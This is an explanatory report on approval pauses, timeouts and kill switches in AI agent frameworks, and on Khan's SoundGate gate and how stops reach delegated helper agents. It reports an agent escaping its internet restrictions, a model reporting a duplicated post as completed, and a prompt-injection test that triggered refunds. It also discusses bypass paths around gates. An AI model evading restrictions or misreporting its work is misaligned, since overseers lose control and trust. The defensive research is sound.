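
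### Effects after a reported timeout

The frameworks differed most in how they handled deadlines. LlamaIndex passed the deadline test. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, the caller received a timeout, but the action still took effect afterwards. In the releases Khan tested, neither the Python version of LangGraph nor Microsoft's framework had a time limit for a whole run, so Khan used the usual workaround of setting the deadline in the surrounding program. Those two results therefore partly reflect the workaround.

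CrewAI passes only on a narrow reading of the test. No tool action took effect after it reported the timeout, but it did not report the timeout until the tool had finished. If a shop allows 30 seconds for a refund tool that needs 50, the caller waits the full 50 seconds and CrewAI then reports a timeout, even though the refund has gone through.

OpenAI's software handles time limits more usefully. An asynchronous tool stopped at its deadline and left no effect. When Khan tried to set a time limit on a blocking tool, the software refused to build that configuration. The developer then has to rewrite the tool or do without the limit, which is inconvenient, but learns of the problem before the shop starts using it.

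In a single run of Crewroom, Joshi found that a command with a three-second limit produced a message that it had timed out after three seconds. The command actually ran to completion and kept the session busy for 45 seconds.

### Temporal, an engine built for reliability

A company worried by these results might move its agent to a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, software designed to let a long process continue from where it stopped after a crash. Temporal records the result of each completed action in a history, which another machine can use to rebuild the run. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, using version 1.30.0 of its Python software and turning off automatic retries so that they could not cause a repeated effect.

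Temporal passed the test for repeated actions. Khan performed an action before an approval request, shut down the program doing the work, delivered the decision and started a new copy that had to rebuild the run from its history. The action happened only once because Temporal looked up the recorded result instead of performing the action again.

The pause did not stop an action on a parallel branch. The action completed while the workflow's status was still "awaiting a decision", so rejecting it afterwards could not prevent it, as in the agent frameworks.

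Cancellation in Temporal depended on heartbeats, short signals that an action sends to show that it is still working. Heartbeats are also the only documented way for a cancellation to reach a running action. A blocking action without heartbeats finished after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same action with heartbeats received the cancellation and did not take effect. An action that ran past its deadline also completed, and Temporal's log recorded the completion after the timeout.

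Khan does not claim that Temporal contradicts its documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the action has to take part, and nowhere suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others. Moving to Temporal would protect the shop from paying a refund twice after a crash, but waiting for the manager's approval would still pause only the branch that needs it.

### How often a model sets up the leak

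The leak can occur only when two steps run in parallel. In a hand-designed workflow, the developer decides whether they do, but in many agents it depends on whether the model's reply contains one tool call or several. Khan therefore measured how often models combined a consequential action with another tool call in the same reply.

Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-up tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. The program stopped each run when the model requested the consequential action, before carrying it out. GPT-4o combined the action with a look-up in 14% of the runs in which it requested the action. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. DeepSeek V4-flash never did it in 975 runs.

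The rates behind these averages differed widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task. Claude did so in 34 of 100 runs of the transfer task but never in the clean-up task. A developer who had tried only one of these tasks could easily have misjudged how safe either model was.

The connection to the model also mattered. Khan had first reached all five model families through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls over this connection, which looked like caution. To test this, Khan removed the consequential tool, leaving two look-ups that gave the models no reason for caution. GPT-4o still requested both together in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models did not do so in any of their 90. Their low rates therefore could not be evidence of caution,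 and Khan repeated the measurement through more direct connections, which gave the figures above. For Gemini and DeepSeek, this also meant moving to newer versions, so differences between their two sets of figures may not be due to the connection alone.

#### Live models on a real framework

Khan next connected four models to a working LangGraph workflow and used the three tasks most likely to produce combined calls. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for 1,200 runs. The effect occurred during the approval pause in 215 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model combined the calls.

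The action leaked after every combined request because Khan had put the approval question on one branch of the workflow and the task's consequential action on another. When a model combined the two calls, LangGraph had to run the action in the same round as the question, and the tests on random workflows had already shown that this causes a leak. Khan acknowledges that the scheduler's behaviour predicts this result and that the only uncertainty was how often the models would combine calls. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement leaked in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and in 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js, again after every combined request.

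The interrupt's placement also limits what a developer can conclude from the 215 leaks. In those runs, the models had requested a harmless look-up alongside the consequential action. LangChain's documentation shows that a developer can put the interrupt inside a tool, so that the tool itself waits for approval. If the shop did this with its refund tool, the same combined request would run the look-up and hold the refund for approval. The 1,200 runs confirm that a misplaced interrupt fails with real models and a real framework, but they do not estimate how often a well-placed one fails.

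#### Ordinary customer service, and tasks with two effects

Khan had written the ten tasks to make combined calls possible, so Khan also used tau-bench, someone else's set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude often looked up several things in parallel but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 sets of calls that included a change also included a look-up.

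GPT-4o put two or more changes into one reply in 9 of its 52 sets, and Claude never did. Combining changes is more dangerous because, if only one of them needs approval, the other can go through while the manager is still deciding.

Khan then tried five tasks that call for two effects, such as releasing software and notifying a team. GPT-4o requested both effects in the same reply in all 500 runs. The result probably differs from tau-bench because a customer-service agent usually has to see the result of one change before it knows what to do next, whereas a team announcement can be written before the release has finished. The refund and e-mail in the shop example are a similar pair. Khan chose the five tasks because they had two effects, and tested only one model on them, so 500 out of 500 is not a rate for business tasks in general.

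Tasks with more than one effect are common enough to matter. In tau-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. These counts are an upper limit on how many of the benchmark's tasks allow changes to be made at the same time, since some changes have to happen in order.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may combine calls more often or less. Even if a model usually makes calls one at a time, a shop can't safely rely on this, because the next model may behave differently. A framework can enforce the sequence by accepting only one tool call per reply, as the agent supplied with tau-bench does, but this slows the agent when a task needs several harmless look-ups. Hostile text can also induce a model to combine calls, so rates measured on ordinary work may understate how often this happens in an agent that reads messages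 from strangers.

### Whether an unmarked action is supposed to run

The obvious objection to Khan's main finding is that the frameworks did what the developer specified. The developer required approval for one action but not for the e-mail, and should have required it for both if the e-mail mattered.

Khan agrees that branches generally should not block each other, but keeps the ordinary expectation that an action marked for approval will wait for the answer.

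This reply is convincing when the action that runs despite the pause is the one the operator wanted to control. That can happen in LangGraph if a developer places the refund step in parallel with the approval step instead of after it. The reply is less convincing for the OpenAI Agents SDK, which attaches the approval to the tool call. There, the call marked for approval waits, but an unmarked call can still run. This counts as a failure only if one believes that pausing a run means pausing all of it.

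LangChain's official documentation gives some support to the belief that an interrupt stops every parallel branch, because it describes interrupts as pausing the graph. Its guidance on parallel branches explains how to match answers to questions when each branch asks one. It doesn't warn developers that a branch that asks nothing will finish its current step even if another branch is interrupted.

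In *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop*, a comparison for developers, Rao (2026) takes the broad view of LangGraph's type of interrupt, writing, "Nothing happens until a decision is made." In the random workflows, this was false for every effect that shared a round with the gate. One article does not show what operators in general believe, and Khan did not survey them. But Rao is an experienced reader who compared the frameworks closely enough to write sample code for each, and a busy shop manager is unlikely to read the documentation more carefully.

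OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the JavaScript version of its agent software, says that a run needing approval pauses at the end of the turn, after the software has dealt with the model's tool calls. Each approval applies to a single call. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in Oakland and San Francisco, and only the San Francisco look-up needs approval. An application can also settle some approvals and leave others open, in which case the settled calls can proceed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which recommends approvals before side effects such as cancellations and edits, is less exact. It says that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", which on its own could suggest that everything pauses.

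A careful reader of that guide would expect the Oakland look-up to run while the San Francisco one waits. The objection is therefore stronger against Khan's verdict on OpenAI than against the one on LangGraph, although Khan tested OpenAI's Python version. The guide still doesn't state outright that an unmarked refund would run in the same way as an unmarked weather report. OpenAI explains the consequence more plainly for its automatic checks, known as guardrails. It tells developers to make the agent wait for the check when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and to run the two in parallel when speed matters more.

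Other frameworks use the same phrase, "human in the loop", for different arrangements, so a buyer who sees "human approval" on a list of features learns little about when the approval happens. According to Rao, AutoGen, the predecessor of Microsoft Agent Framework, treats the person as another participant in the conversation and does not suspend anything. Pydantic AI ends the run and returns a list of calls awaiting approval. In CrewAI, the review comes after the agent has finished its task and all its tools have run, so a manager at the shop would review a refund that the customer had already received.

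Whether the leak is a defect or a design choice, the developer should mark every action that has to wait and put the question before the action or inside the tool that performs it. A one-sentence warning in the documentation, like the one Strands Agents already gives about parallel tools, could prevent most of the misunderstanding.

### Limits of laboratory tests

None of these tests measures how often a stop fails in production. Khan says so directly, and none of the user complaints Khan collected describes a parallel effect occurring during an approval pause. Such effects may be rare, or the people affected may have seen "waiting for approval" and had no reason to look further.

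People use stop functions in everyday work. Joshi's logs cover about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom, during which the person stopped 40 turns and 320 ran to completion. The logs do not record how many of the stopped commands kept running.

The tests also do not cover agent services that run entirely on a vendor's own computers, because Khan's probes need access to the running framework to arrange the steps and record the order of events. A customer of a closed service might catch a leak by comparing the time an e-mail arrived with the time the screen showed a pause. Finding no leak this way would be weak evidence that none exists, because the customer cannot choose which steps run together.

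The results are also specific to the versions tested. Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7 and found the same behaviour in one adjacent release, but LangChain's documentation already refers to version 1.2.12. The documentation still describes the restart of an interrupted step, but not in enough detail to show how that version treats a parallel effect. A company that relies on an approval pause should run the probes against its own version and repeat them after each update. The probes need no model or paid account, so they mainly require a developer's time.

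## A gate outside the agent software: design, proofs and measured results

After the tests, Khan built a fix called SoundGate, a small program that runs as its own process next to the agent framework. The developer puts a few lines of code, called a wrapper, around each tool that has an effect. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends a request to SoundGate, and the tool runs only if SoundGate returns "release". SoundGate does not change how the framework schedules work, so a parallel branch can still run during the pause and a cancelled thread can still keep running, but a wrapped refund tool sends nothing without a release.

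### The admission rule

A request to the gate carries the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect, and a mark showing whether a person has to approve it. The key has to stay the same when a step repeats, because the gate uses the run name and the key together to recognise a second attempt at the same refund. SoundGate makes these checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

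1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has already rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Suppose the agent requests the $180 refund and the e-mail in parallel at 14:00, and the shop requires approval for both. Both requests reach check 4 and wait there while the manager reads the ticket. The manager rejects the refund at 14:05. At 14:10 the retry queue, which has no record of the rejection, submits the refund again under the same run name and key, and check 3 blocks it.

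If the manager approves instead, the gate releases the refund. If the framework then repeats the step, as LangGraph does when it resumes, check 2 rejects the second $180 refund. If the manager cancels the run while the refund is still waiting, the gate drops it, and check 1 rejects anything a surviving thread submits afterwards. An approval that arrives after the cancellation has no effect.

Look-ups do not go through the gate, so the agent can keep reading orders and stock levels while the refund waits. A refusal comes back to the agent as an ordinary result meaning "not performed", and none of the agents in Khan's tests crashed when they received one.

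The gate holds only actions the shop has marked. An e-mail without the mark passes check 5 at 14:00, and the customer reads the promise of $180 while the manager is still deciding. SoundGate ensures that a marked action waits wherever the scheduler places it, but does not settle whether an unmarked action should run during a pause.

The gate records a release before the tool acts, which protects against paying a refund twice but occasionally means that one is never paid. If the gate crashes after saving the release but before its answer reaches the tool, the tool asks again and the gate replies that the refund is a duplicate. The refund never goes out, but the gate's log shows it as released. The shop can catch this only by comparing the log with the payment company's records. Crewroom, Joshi's program, also logs an action before starting it, but after a crash it tells the model to check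 before repeating the action. This makes the customer more likely to be paid, but it relies on the model to check properly.

### Who chooses the key

Khan describes three ways for the wrapper to make the key, and the developer chooses which to use. The developer can write a name such as "refund:order-1001". The wrapper can compute a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input, from everything the tool is about to send. Or the wrapper can use the identifier the framework gives each tool call, provided the framework keeps that identifier when it repeats the step.

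A key that changes on every attempt makes the duplicate check useless. If a step that sends a $10 apology voucher without approval runs twice, the voucher goes out twice. A refund that needs approval comes back to the manager as a new request, even if the manager has already refused it. Khan counts this as a safe failure because the gate still never releases the same run name and key twice, but the shop has paid for two vouchers.

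Sharing a key between two different effects causes the opposite problem. If the customer's order also contained a broken mug, the gate would treat a mug refund under "refund:order-1001" as a repeat of the coffee machine refund and refuse it. The customer would not get the money for the mug, but the refusal would be visible and the developer could fix the key.

An approval in Khan's gate also doesn't fix the amount, because the gate identifies an effect only by its run name and key. If the tool recalculates the price after the manager has approved $180, it could send $210 on the same approval. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes another gate for AI agents, requires what the tool finally sends to match the exact content of the checked request. A shop using SoundGate can get closer to this by including the amount in the key.

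Hashing everything includes the amount automatically, but it can be too strict. When a framework repeats a step, the same code usually runs with the same input, so the hash stays the same. When a model rewrites the e-mail, it may change a few words, which changes the hash, and the gate treats the e-mail as new. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from fields that the developer selects, so the developer can leave out the wording. It recognises duplicates for 24 hours by default and returns the first result instead of a refusal. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key includes the period in which the request was made, so a retry in the next period gets a new key.

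SoundGate detects repeats only within a run. This stops one customer's ticket from interfering with another's, but it also lets the next morning's run refund the same order again under the same key. To prevent that, the shop has to send the payment company a key that is unique across all runs and rely on the company to reject the repeat.

Two test runs in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) show why checking for an existing post before retrying is no substitute for a key. In one, Claude Opus 5.5's request to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn timed out. The model checked the list of posts before publishing again, but the original post arrived late and the announcement appeared twice. The model reported the task as completed. In the other run, it attached a key to a Mastodon announcement before sending it, and only one post appeared even though the request was retried after a timeout.

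Khan's integrations all used names chosen by the developer. None of the three methods has yet been tested across hundreds of different tools.

### What Khan proved, and about what

Khan proved four properties of the admission rule. An effect that needs approval stays on hold until somebody approves it, a rejected effect never goes out, the gate never releases the same effect twice, and it releases nothing from a run after that run has been cancelled. The work used four tools:

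| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, which checks proofs about programs in the language Rust | A model of the gate handling one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
| TLC, which explores systems described in the language TLA+ | Every order of events for up to four runs with three keys each | About 75 million states, no violation |
| TLAPS, which checks proofs about TLA+ descriptions | The same description with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof steps accepted |
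| Loom, which tries the possible orderings of a program's threads | The gate's actual Rust code, with two threads competing | Three scenarios, no failure |

Only Loom examined the code that runs. The other three tools examined a model, a simplified description of what the code should do, and a proof about a model cannot rule out a typing error in the program. Khan tried to check the running code with another tool, but the search got stuck in Rust's standard library before it reached the gate's own logic.

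To check that the running gate matches the model, Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations and compared their answers and records after each one. They never differed. For two runs with two keys each, Khan could compare them in every possible situation, a total of 14,580 steps, and again found no difference. This is very thorough testing, but Khan is careful not to call it a proof.

Tests that always pass may be weak, so Khan deliberately put five errors into the gate. The comparison with the model caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which mattered only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at the same moment.

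The checks also exposed defects. Random testing found that if a refund on hold came in again without its approval mark, the gate released it but left the old request waiting, so a later approval released it a second time. In the corrected version, a held refund stays on hold however often the tool submits it. TLC then found that a rejection arriving after a release left the refund recorded as both released and rejected. Verus flagged the same step, and the gate now refuses such late decisions. Elsewhere, Khan names two different defects, a mix-up between runs that reused a key and a clean-up operation done in the wrong order, so the total number is unclear. Ordinary tests had missed at least some of these defects, even though the program's whole logic fits on a page.

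The gate still depends on software that nobody proved correct for this purpose, including the Rust compiler, the operating system and the code that reads incoming messages. Khan sent the gate 180,000 malformed messages, and none produced a release.

### Measured results

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives two standards for judging a gate. A gate is sound if it lets through no action that breaks the rules, and transparent if it never blocks or changes an action that obeys them. A gate that refuses everything is sound, so results on how many violations get through mean little without results on how many legitimate actions are blocked or changed.

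To test soundness, Khan repeated the 1,200 live-model runs in which 215 effects had happened during the approval pause. With every effect going through SoundGate, none happened during the pause. The gate also stopped all the leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 300 on LangGraph.js. In a harder test, Khan planted in a customer's support ticket an instruction to issue a refund. Across 400 runs with four models, the refund went out during the pause 121 times without the gate and never with it.

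Zero is the expected result for this design, because the wrapper stood directly in front of the effect and the simulated manager rejected every request. The runs are good evidence that Khan connected the gate properly in each framework, but they don't show what happens when an organization connects it badly.

The evidence on transparency is more limited. Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks from the tau-bench retail set with and without the gate, using GPT-4o and approving every request immediately. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. The score was higher without the gate on five tasks, higher with it on three, and the same on the other 12. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible since the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in score caused by the gate. Immediate approval also leaves out the main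 drawback of an approval gate, which is waiting for the manager.

The gate itself added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. On one workstation, it handled up to 375,000 requests per second when it kept its records only in memory.

A shop shouldn't run it that way, because a restart would erase the record of what the gate had released, rejected and cancelled. SoundGate can instead write each decision to disk before answering. In this mode it handled about 12,000 requests per second with 128 programs sending at once, and 124 per second with a single program. Even the lower rate is far more than a shop with thirty refunds a day needs. When Khan killed the gate mid-run and restarted it from the disk record, it still refused duplicates and late requests from cancelled runs.

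### Making sure that every effect reaches the gate

All the proofs and results above depend on complete mediation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) distinguishes what a design specifies from what is true of a particular installation. A design can specify that the gate releases nothing without a valid permission, but somebody has to examine the installation to find out whether every path to the payment company requires that permission. Khan proved what happens on routes that cross the gate and left it to the shop to list the routes.

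Khan offers several ways to secure the condition, and they differ a good deal in strength:

| Method | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | The developer's care | Every tool that the developer wraps | Any tool that the developer forgets |
| Code checker | A program that scans the source code | Direct calls to functions on a list of known effects | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other people's libraries |
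| Private network containing only the gate | Linux | All network traffic from the tool | Files, messages between programs on the same machine, shared memory |
| Filter on each network connection | Linux | Connections from the tool to any address except the gate's | The same as for the private network |
| Filter on system requests and file writes | Linux | Files, messages on the same machine, shared memory | Anything that the operator leaves unfiltered |

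Suppose a developer adds a tool that sends vouchers and forgets the wrapper. If the shop relies on wrappers alone, the system fails open, and the tool sends vouchers even during approval pauses and after cancellations. The gate's log shows nothing unusual, so nobody has a reason to look. A code checker might catch the mistake before the tool goes into use, but not if a library sends the voucher.

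If Linux allows the tool to connect only to the gate, the same mistake fails closed. The tool can't reach the voucher service and produces an error the first time anyone uses it. The developer gets a complaint that vouchers don't work, finds the missing wrapper and adds it. The shop goes without vouchers for an afternoon, which is much better than discovering the mistake in an audit six months later.

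Khan ran all five Python frameworks inside a private network of this kind. The gate worked as before, and Linux blocked a tool with no wrapper from connecting outside that network. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool could use files, local messages and shared memory only when the filter was absent.

The same choice between open and closed arises when the gate is down. A wrapper that goes ahead when it gets no answer turns every crash of the gate into a bypass, so Khan's wrapper refuses. In the tests, no effects went through while the gate was stopped. The shop has to either accept that refunds wait while the gate is down or run a spare. Khan tried three copies of the gate on one machine. After the leading copy was killed, another took over within two seconds and still refused a duplicate.

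#### What the stronger limits cost

SoundGate only answers requests and sends no refunds itself. A tool that can connect only to the gate therefore cannot reach the payment company, even after the gate releases a refund. Khan's confined tests did not have this problem because their effects were harmless stand-ins on the same machine. A real shop needs another component to send released refunds to the payment company, and that component is the natural place to keep the payment key.

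The agent also has to connect to the company that runs its model. Khan's confined tests used scripted steps instead of a model, so they needed no outside connection. A shop would have to run its tools in a separate process from the part that talks to the model, or allow connections to one more address.

Strict limits can also break ordinary software. Joshi notes that a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, may stop programs from looking up network names or using databases if it blocks everything by default. One that allows everything by default causes less trouble but has many holes. Khan's limits work only on Linux, and Khan did not build equivalents for other systems.

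#### How hard the condition is to meet

According to *ZeroGate*, a gate has to cover retries, spare passwords and keys, direct calls to the outside service, and any background programs the agent starts. The paper acknowledges that its research version does not meet this standard against a hostile user. It recommends that operators test their own installation by trying a direct call with the agent's real credentials, and by stopping the gate to see whether the protected action stops too. The second test needs no special knowledge, and a shop could do it with a one-cent refund.

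*ZeroGate* also describes a trial mode in which the gate records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. This helps find tools that nobody has connected yet, but it cannot show that the gate prevents anything.

The audit in *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) gives some idea of how much of a system can meet the condition. It mapped the tools, programs and storage that an agent could reach, looked for paths that produced a protected effect without authorisation, and found 11. All of them were in parts of the system that the design did not claim were impossible to bypass, so they did not contradict its claim. But that claim covered only 110 of the 250 test cases. The other 140 ran in isolation, where they could do no harm. Leaving out the parts that fail is honest as long as the shop knows which parts they are. A vendor who says only that the gate has no known bypass could be describing less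 than half of the system.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts every process that runs on the agent's behalf as part of the agent: the model, the code around it and anything either of them starts. If any of these can act without going through the gate, mediation is incomplete, even if the model never uses the opportunity.

### A gate inside the framework, and other alternatives

The alternative is to fix the frameworks. Three of those that Khan tested already avoid repeating completed effects when a run resumes, but progress on the approval pause has been slower. By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had merged a fix for steps with a single interrupt and closed several related bugs, but the request for a general barrier was still open. Anyone who waits for that barrier also depends on later versions not breaking it.

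*Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that agent frameworks offered in November 2026. The frameworks ran every check that precedes an effect inside the agent's own process, not at the point where the effect takes place. The version of CrewAI that Khan tested had no approval step before a tool call. CrewAI now lets developers insert a check before each call, but some errors in that check let the call go ahead.

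Joshi's Crewroom is a careful attempt to build the stop check inside the agent software. It checks for a stop before every tool start and every new request to the model, rather than only once per step. In Joshi's tests, nothing new started after a stop, but the command already running continued. Joshi also found that Crewroom did not always apply its outright refusals before its other permission rules, although its design specifies that order.

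The case for an outside gate is strong for effects that nobody can undo, mainly because the operating system can enforce the separation. Linux can block one process from reaching the payment company while allowing another, but it cannot easily do this for two functions in the same process. A gate inside the framework therefore depends on developers remembering to use it, even if its logic has been proved correct. SoundGate can also run inside the agent's process, which makes it faster, but Khan acknowledges that this gives up the isolation. For a tool whose mistakes are easy to reverse, a check inside the framework may be enough, and the shop then has one less service to maintain.

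The wrapper that connects the outside gate is 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and Khan did not have to change any framework. The hard part is finding every tool that needs the wrapper, which could be easier with an inside gate at a single point through which all tools run.

Running effects one after another is simpler than either kind of gate, and it stops the leak during the pause. It doesn't stop a cancelled tool from finishing or a resumed step from repeating its effect, so the shop would still need keys and a check on cancelled runs.

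Engines such as Temporal, which record completed work, cover a different part of the problem. Khan recommends them for new systems, arguing that they solve the problem by construction, but Khan's own test of Temporal supports this only for repeated effects. With the SoundGate wrapper added, Temporal also held a parallel effect during the pause, so the two work better together than either does alone.

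*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a much larger design, in which one component decides what an agent may do and a company's existing controls on networks, identities, computers and data carry out the decision. The deciding component monitors the agent at seven points: when it forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the details, commits the action, receives the result and records what happened. At each point, besides allowing or refusing a step, the component can pause the agent, pass the decision to someone else, reduce the agent's powers, change the action, wait for a condition or undo earlier work.

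SoundGate works only at the fifth of these points, the moment of commitment, which Tallam identifies as the last chance to stop an action without having to undo it. Checks at earlier points can catch unwanted combinations of permitted actions. For example, a company may allow an agent to read a customer's file and to send e-mail, but not want it to do one after the other. A component with access to the plan can refuse that combination, whereas SoundGate checks at most two effects, each of which is permitted.

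The evidence for the larger design is weaker. Tallam argues for its guarantees without formally proving them and built only the deciding component, so nobody has tested the whole design on a working agent. An action does not proceed if a required control fails, but companies may let some controls finish after the action and undo it if they report a problem. That is reasonable for a database entry, but a sent e-mail can't be undone, so Tallam requires explicit permission for irreversible actions. A shop could start with a gate at the moment of commitment and add the earlier checks later, because those checks can assess plans but can't reliably stop a refund on their own.

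### What the gate cannot do

SoundGate cannot recall a refund that it has released. If the manager approves at 14:05 and cancels a second later, while the request is on its way to the payment company, the money still leaves. This limits the promise that nothing happens after a cancellation, because a request released earlier can still take effect even though the gate refuses every later one.

Some operations have more than one commit point. A hotel booking may reserve an amount on the customer's card today and collect it next week. Khan treats each stage as a separate effect with its own key and, if necessary, its own approval. If the manager approves the reservation and later rejects the collection, the money stays blocked on the card until someone releases it. The gate cannot treat the two stages as one decision, so the shop has to choose which stage the manager controls. It should usually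 choose the one that nobody can reverse.

Other branches can keep running while an effect is held. While the refund waits, they may read stock levels or account balances that the decision is about to change, and the agent may plan from old figures. Any marked effect that results will wait for its own approval, but the manager may not notice that it is based on outdated figures.

The design partly protects against forged approvals. Each decision must carry a code that only someone with a shared secret can compute, and in Khan's tests the gate refused forged approvals and forged rejections. But anyone who steals the secret can compute a valid code, and if the approval screen shows a manager the wrong request, the manager's approval will still carry a valid code. A compromised gate is worse because it can release anything. The proofs apply only if the running program is the one they describe,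 so anyone who can install a new version has to be trusted or supervised.

Khan designed SoundGate, wrote the proofs and ran every test reported here, and declares no outside funding or competing interest. Khan has also published the software as an installable package, along with the test records and a script that recalculates the main figures. This makes the work unusually easy to check, but no outside group appears to have published a test of the gate or described using it in a business. Several other developers did reproduce, on their own machines, a fault Khan reported in LangGraph, in which a crash at the wrong moment could make a finished step repeat its effect. That is the closest thing to independent confirmation, and it confirms the problem but doesn't test the repair.

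## Stopping work spread over many services and agents

Suppose the manufacturer recalls the coffee machine. The shop's agent now hands parts of the job to helpers, which are agents or programs that it starts for a single task. One helper writes to customers, another sends each buyer a $10 voucher, and another books a courier to collect the old machine. A gate that holds every key could refuse further requests from all of them, but some of this work runs outside the gate, on computers that the shop doesn't own. When the manager presses stop, the signal has to reach those computers too.

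### Escalators, process plants, railways and agents

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes four types of stop. The simplest is the kind on an escalator, where the danger is visible, anyone nearby may press the button, and the machine stops at once, usually without making things worse.

A chemical plant can't stop like that, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and an abrupt halt may release them. Trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

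Stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. In 1898, the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators on the rails. These small charges exploded under the wheels of the next train, whose driver had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

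Software agents can present all of these difficulties at once. Control over them is also divided, because the developer, the company using the agent and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of the work. Perez adds that a capable agent may work around a stop. The recall could continue after the manager's stop even without such resistance.

### What is still running after the halt

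Say the manager halts the main agent at 14:00. The program that reads the message queue keeps processing the messages still waiting there. A scheduled job will send reminders at 02:00. The voucher helper already has its instructions and keeps working through the list of buyers. Its credential, the digital key that the voucher service accepts as proof of permission, is still valid. The courier company has accepted 300 bookings and, unless somebody cancels them, will send its vans.

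Work in any of these services or agents can silently bypass a stop. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military supply system whose main screen confirms a stop while a helper keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

### Telling every helper to stop

The obvious remedy is for the main agent to send the cancellation to its helpers, and for each helper to pass it to any it has started, but some messages may not arrive. Suppose the agent has three helpers, each of those has started three, and each of these has started another three, which makes 39 in all. If each message has a 99% chance of arriving, the chance that all 39 arrive is 0.99³⁹, or about 68%, so nearly one stop in three would miss at least one helper. Sending each message twice raises the chance to 99.6% if the failures are independent, but a broken link would block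 both copies.

If a helper misses the cancellation message, every helper below it misses it too. Killing a helper before it passes the message on has the same effect. A helper may also start a new one while the cancellation is being passed down, so the shop should block new delegation before it cancels. Each helper should confirm that it has stopped, but a missing reply, like a timeout, leaves the outcome unknown.

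Helpers also need to verify who is giving the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

### Keeping a register of delegated work

If a register lists every task, where it runs and which credential it uses, the manager can cancel each task directly, even if the helper that started it has crashed. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to inventory their agents and give each one its own identity. If the voucher helper and the courier helper share a credential, the shop cannot revoke it for only one of them. The Australian Government's technical standard for AI similarly requires agencies retiring a system to deal with each agent as well as the computing resources that agents share.

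A register covers only the work somebody enters in it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which agents pass tasks to whichever agent has the right skill or tool, and warns that central oversight of these networks may not be possible. If the courier's agent asks another firm's agent to find a van, neither agent will be in the shop's register.

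Making registration a condition of doing any work avoids this problem. OpenAI built such a system for its research computers in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets a number from a central service and sends it with each request for output from a model. The software running the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also ends if the central service fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the software doesn't have to contact the central service every time. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the company put the check there because all requests for model output pass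 through a few shared routes, whereas researchers write their own job code and change it constantly.

The design stops the model but not the rest of the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a process may keep running after it loses its authorisation. A voucher program that the model finished writing at 13:50 no longer needs the model and could run all night.

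The 35 seconds also begin only when the instruction arrives, so a faster switch does not shorten the minutes or hours that people spend deciding whether to send it. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at it three minutes later, yet the run ended only when somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours after that. The automatic stop had failed, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting that this caused confusion over whether the run should have stopped at all.

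### Credentials that outlive the stop

Many services don't ask anyone before accepting a request. They look at the credential, see that it has not expired, and do the work. Suppose the voucher helper makes two calls a second with a credential valid for an hour, and the manager stops the main agent just after the helper received it. The helper can then make

**2 calls per second × 3,600 seconds = 7,200 calls**

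before the voucher service turns it away. At $10 a voucher, the shop has given away $72,000 since the manager pressed stop. Revoking the credential would not help, because this service never checks for revocation.

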